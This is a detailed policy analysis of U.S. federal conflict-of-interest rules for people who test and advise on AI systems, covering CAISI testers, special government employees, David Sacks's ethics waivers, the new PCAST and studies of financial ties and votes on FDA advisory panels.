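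SGEs must obey section 208, but three other rules are weaker for them, starting with the one on outside pay. Section 209 prohibits anyone but the government from paying a regular employee for government work, so a vendor can't top up a tester's salary. The prohibition does not apply to SGEs or to anyone who serves without pay, so a company may keep paying its own executive for days spent advising the government.

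The second is about acting for others. Regular employees generally may not represent a private party before federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's section 203, on paid representation, and the parallel rule in *18 U.S.C. Section 205* (2025), SGEs face this limit only in matters involving specific parties. They must also have worked on the matter themselves, or it must be pending in a department where they have served for more than 60 days in the past year. An adviser in the second week of an appointment at the Commerce Department could therefore represent a vendor in a contract dispute with the department, as long as the adviser had not worked on that dispute as an official.

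The third is disclosure. SGEs must generally file a financial report with their agency, but few of these reports are public. According to Warren and Stansbury's (2025) summary of a bill they sponsored, *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, only SGEs who are classified above the top general pay grade and serve for more than 60 days currently have to disclose publicly. Taking a lower salary can be enough to avoid public disclosure.

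Most regular staff don't disclose publicly either, but file confidentially or not at all. In 2026 the government was moving some career positions into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. In *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026), OGE let each position keep the filing status it had before the move.

Warren and Stansbury put the number of SGEs at about 40,000, of whom roughly 97% sit on advisory committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets requirements for those committees that don't apply to individual advisers. An agency must give each committee a charter, balance the points of view among its members, announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, and give the public access to committee papers. It must also take steps to stop the appointing official or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the advice.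 The act covers groups that advise collectively, so an official who telephones ten executives one at a time for their individual opinions generally does not need a charter. It also doesn't cover a group made up entirely of regular federal employees, such as a team of CAISI testers.

Other people who work on evaluations may not be government employees, and different rules can apply to them even when they run the same test. Industry representatives on committees speak openly for companies, and those on FDA panels are exempt from conflict rules, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Contractors' staff follow their contracts, and section 208 does not apply to them. Guest researchers, whom NIST has long hosted in its laboratories, usually remain employees of their university or company, and any limits on them come from the agreement they work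 under. By contrast, an expert on loan from a university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must obey section 208 during the assignment.

Warren and Stansbury argue that agencies have exploited these differences. They cite the investor Carl Icahn, who advised President Trump during his first term without becoming a government employee, and say he should have been an SGE. An adviser with no appointment has no official role to recuse himself from.

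### Exemptions and waivers

OGE exempts holdings it considers too small or too remote to matter. It raised the basic limit for shares from $5,000 to $15,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002), and inflation has since eroded much of that increase. Each limit in the table applies to the combined holdings of the official, the official's spouse and their minor children.

| What the official holds | Kind of work | Limit |
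|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a company that is a party | Test of that company's system | $15,000 in all the parties |
| Listed shares in an affected company that is not a party | Test of a rival's system | $25,000 in all affected companies, including any parties |
| Listed shares in the affected industry | Standard for all developers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |
| Fund that concentrates on the affected industry | Any | $50,000 in all such funds |
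| Diversified fund | Any | None |

The share exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so even a small holding in a private company is not exempt. A holding that passes the limit loses its exemption entirely, even if it grew only because share prices rose. A tester whose holding rises from $14,000 to $16,000 in this way must stop work on that vendor's system, sell the excess or obtain a waiver.

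Another exemption lets SGEs on advisory committees work on matters of general applicability that affect their outside employer, provided the matter affects the employer only as one of a class. OGE's example is a chemist at a large drug company who helps write standards for trials of AIDS vaccines while the company is developing such a vaccine. A vendor's research director could likewise sit on a committee that wrote testing standards for AI. The exemption covers the director's job but not any stock in the employer, so most senior staff of AI companies would also need a waiver unless their holdings were small and publicly traded.

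A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial conflict. It must come from the official responsible for the person's appointment before the work begins. Under section 208(b)(1), which covers any employee, that official must find that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the person's work for the government. The official may consider the size of the interest, its share of the person's wealth, the person's role and how much discretion that role involves. Praise for the person's character does not count. The waiver may cover all of the person's duties without listing them.

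Section 208(b)(3) sets an easier test, available only for SGEs on advisory committees. The appointing official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The official can consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find an equally good expert without the conflict. A stake too large for a waiver under the first test may therefore still qualify for one under the second. Most people who understand the newest AI systems have worked for the companies that build them, so an agency could argue that almost anyone it wanted to appoint would be hard to replace.

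Neither kind of waiver needs OGE's approval. Agencies must consult OGE when "practicable" and send it a copy. The public can see waivers on request, although an agency may black out some information. Both tests are weak because the person who decides has usually just chosen the adviser and wants them to start. President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, David Sacks, worked under waivers of the first kind.

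### Personal relationships and former employers

OGE's impartiality rule, section 2635.502 of the standards of conduct, covers ties that raise doubts even when no money is involved. Under the rule, employees should stay out of a matter involving specific parties if they have a close tie to one of them and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Such ties include a business relationship with the party, a relative's job there, active membership in the organisation, and having worked for it within the past year.

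A Defense Department employee who tests a contractor's avionics may continue when an adult child joins the contractor's personnel office, because the child's work has nothing to do with the tests. But in the jet engine example, the manufacturer's aviation chief is the tester's lifelong best friend. Friendship isn't on the list of ties, but OGE concludes that the tester could reasonably expect it to raise questions about impartiality. The rule relies on the employee to raise the problem, which is a limitation in a field where evaluators and vendors' safety staff often come from the same few laboratories and know each other well.

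An agency can authorise an employee to continue if the government's interest in having that person do the work outweighs doubts about their impartiality. It need not put the decision in writing unless someone asks it to. After that authorisation, the employee may no longer recuse over the same problem, so a tester who felt uneasy about judging former colleagues could have to do it. FDA officials told GAO that OGE's regulations generally prohibit them from publishing such authorisations, including those that concern friendships, although the public can read waivers for panel members' shares.

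A longer ban applies if a former employer made a large payment outside its usual pay and benefits after learning that the person was going into government. The person must then generally stay out of specific matters involving that employer for two years.

Recent presidents have also required political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. President Biden's January 2021 pledge barred appointees for two years from working on specific matters involving a former employer. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and appears not to have issued another. Career testers never had to sign the pledge, but their political superiors, who did, are now subject to the ordinary one-year limit on work involving a former employer.

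### Leaving for a vendor

Section 208 applies to a future employer once the official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement to take one. OGE's rules apply earlier. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of those rules, employees who are "seeking" a job must stay out of matters that would directly and predictably affect the prospective employer. An employee triggers the rule by sending the vendor a CV or by answering a vendor's approach with anything other than a refusal. A tester who answers a recruiter with "let's talk once this evaluation is finished" should stop work on the evaluation.

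Section 207 restricts when former employees may contact the government on someone else's behalf. They may never represent others before the government on a specific-party matter in which they took part personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year after leaving, or two years for the most senior. An SGE who served fewer than 60 days in the year before leaving is exempt from the one-year ban.

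These rules do not prevent a tester from taking a job with the vendor. Someone who tested a vendor's model on Friday could join its safety team on Monday and privately explain how CAISI designs its tests, as long as they disclosed no confidential information. The lifetime ban would stop them from calling CAISI to argue about that evaluation, but it may not cover the vendor's next model, because a new model tested under a new agreement may count as a new matter.

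Section 207's cooling-off rule limits contact with a former agency, so it works best on people whom a vendor would hire for their contacts, such as a CAISI director or a senior Commerce official. It does little to reduce the value of a vendor job to an engineer who would be hired to build or test systems. A limit on contact also might not have removed the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners.

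### Who enforces the rules

Each agency has an ethics official who reviews disclosure forms and advises staff. OGE writes the rules and oversees the agencies' programmes, but it can't prosecute anyone. Inspectors general investigate, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case. Violating section 208 can lead to civil fines and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. Breaking the impartiality rule leads at most to discipline by the employee's own agency. Rivals and members of the public can't sue under section 208.

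Prosecutions under section 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, are rare. TRAC, an organisation that collects federal enforcement records, had counted two in fiscal year 2026 by August. The low figure is hard to interpret, because ethics officials may stop most conflicts before they become crimes, or the remaining conflicts may go unnoticed. Some of the enforcers also depend on the president for their jobs. In early 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, and then OGE's director, David Huitema, about two months into a five-year term.

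### Three evaluators

A staff tester at CAISI who owns $20,000 of a vendor's listed shares, and no other stock in AI companies, may not evaluate that vendor's model, because the limit is $15,000. Selling a little over $5,000 of the shares would lift the restriction immediately. Without selling anything, the tester may help write a standard for all developers, where the limit for one company is $25,000. The tester may also evaluate a rival's model, because the limit is $25,000 for holdings in companies that are not parties to the evaluation. This is allowed even though a harsh report on the rival could raise the value of the tester's shares.

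The ethics rules are most precise about shareholdings, but a job at the vendor could be a larger temptation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a favorable report raised the vendor's share price by 5%. A tester with $20,000 of shares would gain $1,000, and one who held $15,000, the legal limit, would gain $750. A job at the vendor might pay an extra $200,000 a year.

A recruit from an AI company has a harder problem. Suppose she left last month with $400,000 of shares in the company, which is still private. No exemption applies, so she can't test her former employer's model or help write a standard that would directly affect the company's value. She may also have to avoid testing its closest rivals' models, which would leave little of CAISI's work that she could do.

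CAISI could ask for a waiver under section 208(b)(1), but someone would have to certify that a stake of $400,000, perhaps most of her savings, was not substantial enough to matter. The agency could instead require her to sell the stake as a condition of the job. In an example in OGE's standards of conduct, the Air Force may require this of an employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an engine manufacturer and is being considered for a post developing a fighter aircraft. An agency normally allows up to 90 days for such a sale, and the seller may be able to defer the tax. But a private company may restrict who can buy its shares, and there may be no market for them. CAISI could give her longer for those reasons, but she would have to stay off conflicting work until the sale went through.

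Even after she sells her stake, the impartiality rule bars her from testing her old employer's systems until a year after she resigned, unless the agency authorises the work. If the company paid her a special leaving bonus, she must probably wait two years. After that, she may test the work of her former team. These rules treat her more strictly than the tester with listed shares, and they should, since her stake is twenty times as large. They also make it harder to hire someone who knows how the systems work.

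Suppose an agency appoints an unpaid adviser as a special government employee (SGE) for up to 130 days, and he also runs a venture capital fund with stakes in 30 AI start-ups. Section 208 applies to him even though he draws no government salary, but his fund may keep paying him. Because he is a general partner, the fund's interests count as his own, and so do those of his fellow general partners. He may not take part in a test of any company in the portfolio. He also may not work on a standard for all developers if it would directly affect the start-ups, because their shares are not publicly traded.

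If he sits on an advisory committee, his agency can use the easier waiver test and certify that it needs him. If he advises an official individually, the agency must find that his stakes are not substantial, which is difficult when his career and fortune depend on them. But he needs no waiver to recommend that the government encourage investment in AI, speed up its adoption or avoid new rules for the economy as a whole, even though that advice could be worth more to his fund than any single test result.

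### The 2025 reform bill

On 10 April 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and 11 other senators introduced the *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (SEER Act). Representative Melanie Stansbury and four others introduced the House version the same day. Both bills aimed mainly at SGEs who advise officials individually and at the chairs and vice chairs of advisory committees.

For these people, the bill would extend section 208 to any distinct part of a larger matter if that part would be a particular matter on its own and affected an organisation they worked for or led. The venture capitalist could no longer treat a proposal on compulsory testing as one item in a discussion of economic policy. Every section 208(b)(1) waiver for an SGE would need OGE's agreement. Agencies would have to publish those waivers online within 14 days for individual advisers and committee leaders. Committee leaders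 could not use the easier waiver test.

The bill would also prohibit these SGEs from communicating officially with an agency that regulates, buys from or is taking action against a large company that they own or run. "Large" includes any for-profit company with an average market value or revenue above $1 billion over three years. This prohibition might not cover our venture capitalist, because his fund and its start-ups could all be too small, and the bill leaves OGE to define ownership. The government would publish a list of SGEs outside advisory committees, with a running count of the days each has served. After 60 days, all SGEs would be subject to the ordinary ethics rules, except those on outside income, which would apply after 130 days.

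Neither version has left committee. PolicySoup's *SEER Act 2025* listed the Senate bill at the committee stage in June 2026, and Modern Action's *SEER Act of 2025* reported in August that the House bill had no vote scheduled. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Republicans control this Congress, and every sponsor was a Democrat or an independent who sits with the Democrats. The sponsors' summary also named Elon Musk and other members of the administration as examples of the problem. A later bill might advance further if its sponsors came from both parties.

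### Influences outside the law

Ethics law is least useful against loyalty. Someone who spent six years at a vendor, believes in its mission and considers its safety team the best in the field has no financial interest in the vendor once they no longer own its shares. The impartiality rule applies for a year after the person leaves the vendor, but their beliefs may last much longer. The bank regulators Kwak describes seem to have sided with people they regarded as their own kind, and they could have done so while complying fully with section 208.

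Federal ethics law covers an employee who applies for an outside job or answers a recruiter, but not an evaluator who has spoken to no employer and simply knows that three companies hire most people with these skills and read CAISI's reports. Congress could hardly make hoping for a future job a crime without disqualifying every ambitious engineer in the government.

Superiors may also have political reasons for wanting a particular result. A Commerce official who softened a report to please a large donor to the president's party would gain no money personally, so section 208 would not apply. OGE's list of organisations whose active members should consider recusal explicitly excludes political parties. The standards of conduct include a general principle against favouring any private organisation, but the official's own department would have to enforce it.

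An evaluator who fears dismissal has, in the ordinary sense, a large financial interest in pleasing whoever can order it. But OGE exempts interests that arise from a federal salary, except where employees would be deciding their own pay. It could hardly do otherwise, since every paid federal employee has such an interest.

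## Ethics waivers and advisers with stakes in AI companies

The case of David Sacks shows how waivers can work for someone close to the president. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He helped set the policy under which CAISI works, though he never tested an AI system himself. While in the role, he remained a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded that has stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

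In December 2024, Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge". A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cites press reports from that month that the role had shrunk because he did not want to give up Craft or go through Senate confirmation. The president appointed him as a special government employee, which allowed Craft to keep paying him.

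Posts that need Senate confirmation come with more public commitments. In 2025, for example, the nominee for US Chief Technology Officer described steps to avoid conflicts of interest, including recusal from certain matters, in a letter published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025). Sacks's post required no such letter.

### What the two waivers allowed

On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for work on digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The memo covers only "particular matters of general applicability", so Sacks could help write a rule for every crypto company but could not work on a contract or lawsuit involving a company he had invested in. This is narrower than the "blanket" waiver that The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* describes.

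Warrington relied heavily on how much Sacks had sold to justify the waiver. Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto assets, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks personally. Warrington said the remaining private stakes in crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's total investments. He acknowledged that Sacks's work could change the value of those stakes, but judged them "not so substantial" that they would affect Sacks's integrity.

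OGE lets agencies consider how large a stake is relative to an official's wealth, but in May 2025 the public could not tell how much Sacks's 3.8% was worth, because he had filed his financial disclosure confidentially. If his investments were worth $1 billion, stakes of 3.8% would be worth $38 million, and a policy that raised their value by a tenth would earn him $3.8 million. The ordinary limit for an official writing an industry standard is $50,000 of listed shares. Judging a stake by its share of a person's wealth makes some sense, because a rich person may care less about a given sum, but it also lets the richest advisers keep the largest stakes.

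A year later, Warrington used the same statutory phrase in a much smaller case. Raw Story's *White House quietly hands Trump's anti-fraud chief a curious exemption* describes an April 2026 waiver for Jetson Leder-Luis, a professor helping to run an anti-fraud task force, whose wife held Amazon stock units worth a projected $237,558. A reader who saw only each memo's conclusion could not tell the two cases apart.

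The waiver for AI followed in June 2025. According to Axios's (2025) report on the White House memo, Sacks was apparently selling his holdings in the companies that build the largest AI systems or rent out the computing power for them, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These sales matter most for government testing because CAISI tests xAI's models, and an adviser who has sold all his xAI shares does not directly gain or lose from the results.

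Sacks still had plenty at stake in AI policy. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by NPR, found from public documents that he and Craft had kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count does not show how much money is in each company or how much each depends on AI, but some of the holdings were clearly relevant. Craft's investments include Replit, a start-up that sells an AI coding tool, and the defence contractor Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Companies like these would gain from faster adoption of AI, more government spending on it and fewer rules, whichever vendor did best in a CAISI test.

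### The argument over the waivers

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Like a pardon, a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution under section 208 for the work it covers. But the comparison overstates the legal effect, because a waiver covers only the interests the official has disclosed and the kinds of work it names, and it does not excuse bribery.

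Warren's more specific complaint was about who had checked the White House's reasoning. Warrington wrote that he had consulted OGE, as the law requires, but that the decision lay within the White House's "sound discretion". President Trump had dismissed OGE's director the month before, and by May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative and so a member of the president's cabinet. Warren asked Greer when the White House had consulted OGE and whether it had followed OGE's recommendation. Under the SEER Act, the White House would have needed OGE's agreement.

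Sacks defended himself on his podcast. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He also said OGE had approved his waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts among Craft's investments.

Sacks's claim about cost may well be true, since an investor who sells a growing company early gives up its later gains. But the critics objected to the stakes he kept, not the ones he sold. His claim about OGE is harder to reconcile with the memo, because Warrington described only a consultation, and Sacks would not have needed a waiver if he had no conflict. Both sides could therefore have agreed that he had a legal conflict. They disagreed about whether it was large enough to matter, which the law left the White House to decide.

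The dispute grew in late 2025, when the New York Times published an investigation into hundreds of Sacks's investments. Its five reporters concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his post, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks denied it. While the reporters were still working, a defamation law firm he had hired sent the paper threatening letters. Several technology executives defended him, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Salesforce's Marc Benioff, who said Sacks had never been "sharper or more necessary".

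Sacks's defenders made a serious argument that the government needs people who understand a fast-moving industry from the inside, and that few of them will sell all their holdings for a temporary job. Sacks had made the same case for himself when he proposed to spend half his time in Silicon Valley. The argument is strongest for technical advice that officials cannot get elsewhere. It is weaker for a post that gives one investor a leading role in writing policy for his own industry, since the government could hear his views without giving him that role. The vendors' executives who defended him also had their own reasons to do so. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months for the executive order against state AI laws that Sacks helped to shape and President Trump signed that December.

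The same order shows why a personal financial motive is so hard to prove. Officials shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, so he could not simply dictate policy. He also appears to have believed in the idea. Steve Bannon, the president's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's AI policies, said he objected mainly to Sacks's judgement, not his conflicts of interest. Selling every share in Craft would have met Clark's objection but not Bannon's.

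### The 130-day count

On 17 September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had passed the 130-day limit for special government employees. They calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, or on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day.

Their letter, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published, also gives the other side's account. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted the days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser. OGE's rule counts any day with more than minimal government work, so the White House's method would be correct if it included days when Sacks took official calls in California, but not otherwise. The lawmakers asked for a list of the days and the name of the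 person counting them.

Part-days generally count in full, so two and a half days of government work a week may use up three days of the 130-day allowance. At that rate Sacks would have reached the limit in about 43 weeks, by mid-November 2025. He was still in the job in March 2026, when he told Bloomberg that his 130 non-consecutive days were over, according to *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026). If he worked exactly 130 days between the inauguration and that interview, he averaged little more than two days a week, which is possible but light for someone leading the administration's work on two industries.

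Even proof that Sacks worked a 131st day would not have shown that he broke the law, because an SGE who exceeds an honest estimate usually keeps the status for the rest of that year. The stronger question for the White House is how many days it expected him to work when his second year began in January 2026, since by then it had seen how much he worked in his first. A published log of his days would have answered most of the lawmakers' questions. Without one, the system relies on good faith. According to the Revolving Door Project, SGEs in practice keep their own count, and there is no mechanism to remove those who stay too long.

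### The president's science council

Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Sacks said the new role would let him make recommendations on a wider range of technology. The Revolving Door Project still listed him as co-chair in July 2026. The March report predicted that he would be much further from the centre of power, but in September CBS News still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

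President Trump named the council's first 13 members in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Oracle founder Larry Ellison and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The Revolving Door Project counted one scientist among the 13, whereas earlier councils included doctors, academics and research scientists.

These members want different things from AI policy. Google and Meta develop models, so strict testing could delay their products or a rival's. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many developers and gain when the whole industry grows. Oracle rents out computing power. None of them would gain much from a government report that makes customers more cautious about AI in general.

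Section 208 would apply to the members if the president appointed them as special government employees for their own expertise, but not if he appointed them to speak for their companies. Public reporting on the council does not show which status they hold or whether any of them has a waiver. A journalist or congressional office could ask the White House for any waivers.

If the members are special government employees (SGEs), Brin and Zuckerberg own far too many shares to qualify for any exemption, so each would need a waiver to join a discussion of compulsory testing. The White House could use the easier waiver test that applies to advisory committees.

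A council whose members' commercial interests are public has some merit. Everyone knows what Huang sells, so readers can discount his advice on chips more easily than that of a professor with undisclosed consulting fees. This works when members argue in public under their own names, but much less well for a joint report, where readers cannot see who asked for which sentence.

On 15 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, held its first official meeting and agreed to commission such a report from the council, on the risks of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects for it: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last could easily include who tests AI systems and what happens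 when one fails.

The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that when it met again on 12 November, it discussed these attacks and how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to report them without fear of legal consequences. There was no sign of a finished council report by early December.

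Readers can judge how openly the new council works by comparing it with its predecessor under President Biden. On 23 April 2024, in a public meeting streamed online, the earlier council discussed a report on using AI in research and considered whether to approve it, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The Federal Advisory Committee Act still allows important discussions to be private. An agency can close a meeting to protect national security, which might apply to much of a report on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Small working groups that report back to the full committee generally don't have to meet in public. Outsiders might therefore see only the final vote. They would learn more if the council published its members' recusals and the changes each company had asked for.

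### How an adviser can affect a test

Sacks and the council can influence what resources CAISI has, what it works on and who runs it, but neither can order it to change a result.

The clearest documented example is CAISI's mandate. *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025), an article by the law firm Mintz, calls Sacks the lead architect of the administration's AI Action Plan. In the final plan, published in July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate advanced American systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. NIST later presented CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a response to the plan. So an adviser with investments in American technology companies helped write a document that directed government testers towards those companies' foreign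 competitors.

This is evidence of influence over which systems CAISI examined, but it does not show that Sacks's investments caused the choice, because security officials and members of Congress from both parties had their own reasons to worry about Chinese AI. It does not show that anyone changed the findings about DeepSeek either. The plan also gave CAISI more work, which an adviser opposed to all government testing would have had little reason to support.

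Budgets are another route for influence, since a cut can help a vendor even if every tester stays honest. The council could advise the president to expand CAISI, keep it at its present size or hand its work to private auditors. The documents about Sacks's waivers and the council contain no recommendation on CAISI's budget. If the council's risk report includes one, readers can compare it with the members' interests and see whether the next budget request follows it.

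Influence over appointments would be the hardest to trace. An adviser can praise or oppose a candidate for CAISI director in a phone call that leaves no record, and the Commerce Secretary may give a different reason for the choice. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which could give presidential advisers more direct access to the testers. To show that an adviser had used this access on a vendor's behalf, an investigator would need messages, calendars or testimony from someone involved.

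An adviser's public statements could also influence evaluators. In the September interview, Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI harming people was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for the safety of their technology. A CAISI manager who heard this might hesitate to publish an alarming result, although there is no evidence that anyone did. Sacks could hold that opinion without owning any shares, and neither a waiver nor a recusal would change it.

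## What FDA advisory panels show about financial ties and votes

The Sacks case cannot show whether a financial stake changes an adviser's advice, because nobody knows what he would have recommended without one. The FDA's advisory panels provide better evidence. For decades, outside experts on these panels have voted in public on new drugs, and the FDA has recorded which of them had money from the companies involved. Researchers have used these records to compare thousands of votes by experts with and without financial ties.

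### How a panel works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. The two that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. At a typical meeting, the company that wants to sell the drug, known as the sponsor, presents its evidence, and members of the public may speak. The panel then discusses the drug and votes yes or no on a question such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA makes the final decision. Most committee members are special government employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute applies to them.

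Before each meeting, members fill in a form listing any investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and patents related to the topic. If FDA staff find a conflict, they either exclude the member or decide that the panel needs them and seek a waiver. Officials told GAO that they rely on these disclosures and do not check them against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

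When the FDA waives a panel member's financial conflict, it must publish the type and size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025 it let a member who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms vote on an injection for leg pain. According to the waiver, the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The White House counsel made the same kind of comparison for Sacks, but the FDA also published the dollar range.

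### The first studies of votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie then worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert declared a financial tie to an affected company. The FDA excluded committee members for a conflict only 1% of the time.

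One study looked at 76 FDA advisory meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. It compared members who had financial ties with untied members at the same meeting, who had heard the same evidence. Members with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug (for example, 66% voting yes instead of 60%). Oddly, the link came from members with ties to the sponsor's competitors, who were 20% more likely to vote yes. Members with ties to the sponsor itself seemed less likely to support its drug, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison, so the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction.

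Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had financial ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no result changed. The smaller margins are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous yes vote reduces the margin.

In 2005, at a well-known meeting outside their sample, a panel considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Reporters covered this meeting because it was so striking, so it is weak evidence about the average panel. But it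 shows that members with financial ties can cast a decisive block of votes.

The FDA did not dispute the calculations but objected to how Lurie and colleagues interpreted them. It argued that a member who owns shares in a competitor votes against their own interest by voting for the new drug. On that reading, the data showed that members tended to vote against the companies that paid them.

The FDA's point about competitors was reasonable. A study of conflicts of interest should test whether people favour their own interests, and counting every yes vote as a vote for industry obscures this. But the agency then claimed too much, because the result for sponsors rested on those 11 meetings. Its screening may also have removed the members with the strongest ties to sponsors before they could vote. Lurie and colleagues suggested another explanation for the puzzle, that taking money from any drug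 company may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the whole industry.

The FDA then hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the work on a larger sample. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) analysed 172 meetings from 2001 to early 2008, including some on medical devices and vaccines. It found no evidence that members tended to vote in their own financial interest. Members with ties to competitors again voted for the drug more often than expected, casting 95 yes votes compared with about 83 predicted by a simulation.

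This time, removing members with financial ties would have changed seven of 139 outcomes. Six of the changes would have created or broken a tied vote. The seventh would have reversed a 2007 vote on the nasal flu vaccine FluMist. The panel voted 9 to 6 that the vaccine's benefits would exceed its risks for children between one and five with no history of wheezing.

Both studies had an important flaw. Some experts had ties to both the sponsor and a competitor, and the researchers counted them in both groups. Ackerley and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could say which vote would serve such an expert's interest. They also treated a small consulting fee and a large shareholding as equal.

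### Whether a vote moves the share price

Joseph Golec and John Vernon, in the FDA-funded paper *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (2009), examined share prices around 24 drug committee meetings held in 2006 to find out whether a panel's vote was worth much to a shareholder. They estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved, given the market that day, and treated the rest of the movement as the effect of the vote.

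Fourteen meetings dealt with general topics, such as how to test a whole class of products. Affected shares moved by an average of 0.09% over three trading days, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the ten meetings on specific drugs, shares in the 12 companies involved fell by an average of 2.5%, but only because one company's shares fell by 38%. The other 11 rose by about 0.8% on average.

Golec and Vernon concluded that panel meetings rarely move share prices. If so, most members with a few shares have little to gain from their vote, and federal ethics rules are right to allow larger holdings for work on general standards than for work on one company's product. But their method detects only surprises. When investors already expect a drug to win approval, the share price includes most of the drug's value before the vote, and a shareholder on the panel could still lose that value if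 the panel votes against the drug. The average also hides the most important case, the 38% loss, in which a member holding the $50,000 that FDA policy then allowed under a waiver would have lost about $19,000. Share price data don't cover consulting fees, which were the most common kind of tie in the larger sample.

### Ties to one company only

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated out the experts with ties to both a drug's sponsor and its competitors, whom earlier studies had counted twice. The study used 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely than untied members to vote in its favour (odds ratio 1.49). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not detectably different from untied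 members (odds ratio 1.16, well within the range of chance). The largest effect was among members who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone (odds ratio 4.97).

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. It compares odds, which here are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. Suppose members with no financial ties vote yes 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises the odds to 2.24, or a probability of about 69%. For advisory board members, the ratio of 4.97 raises them to 7.46, or about 88%. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports a talk in which Kanter, as she now signs her work, put the average effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points, close to the nine calculated here. The gap depends on the starting point. If untied members vote yes 90% of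 the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises this only to 93%.

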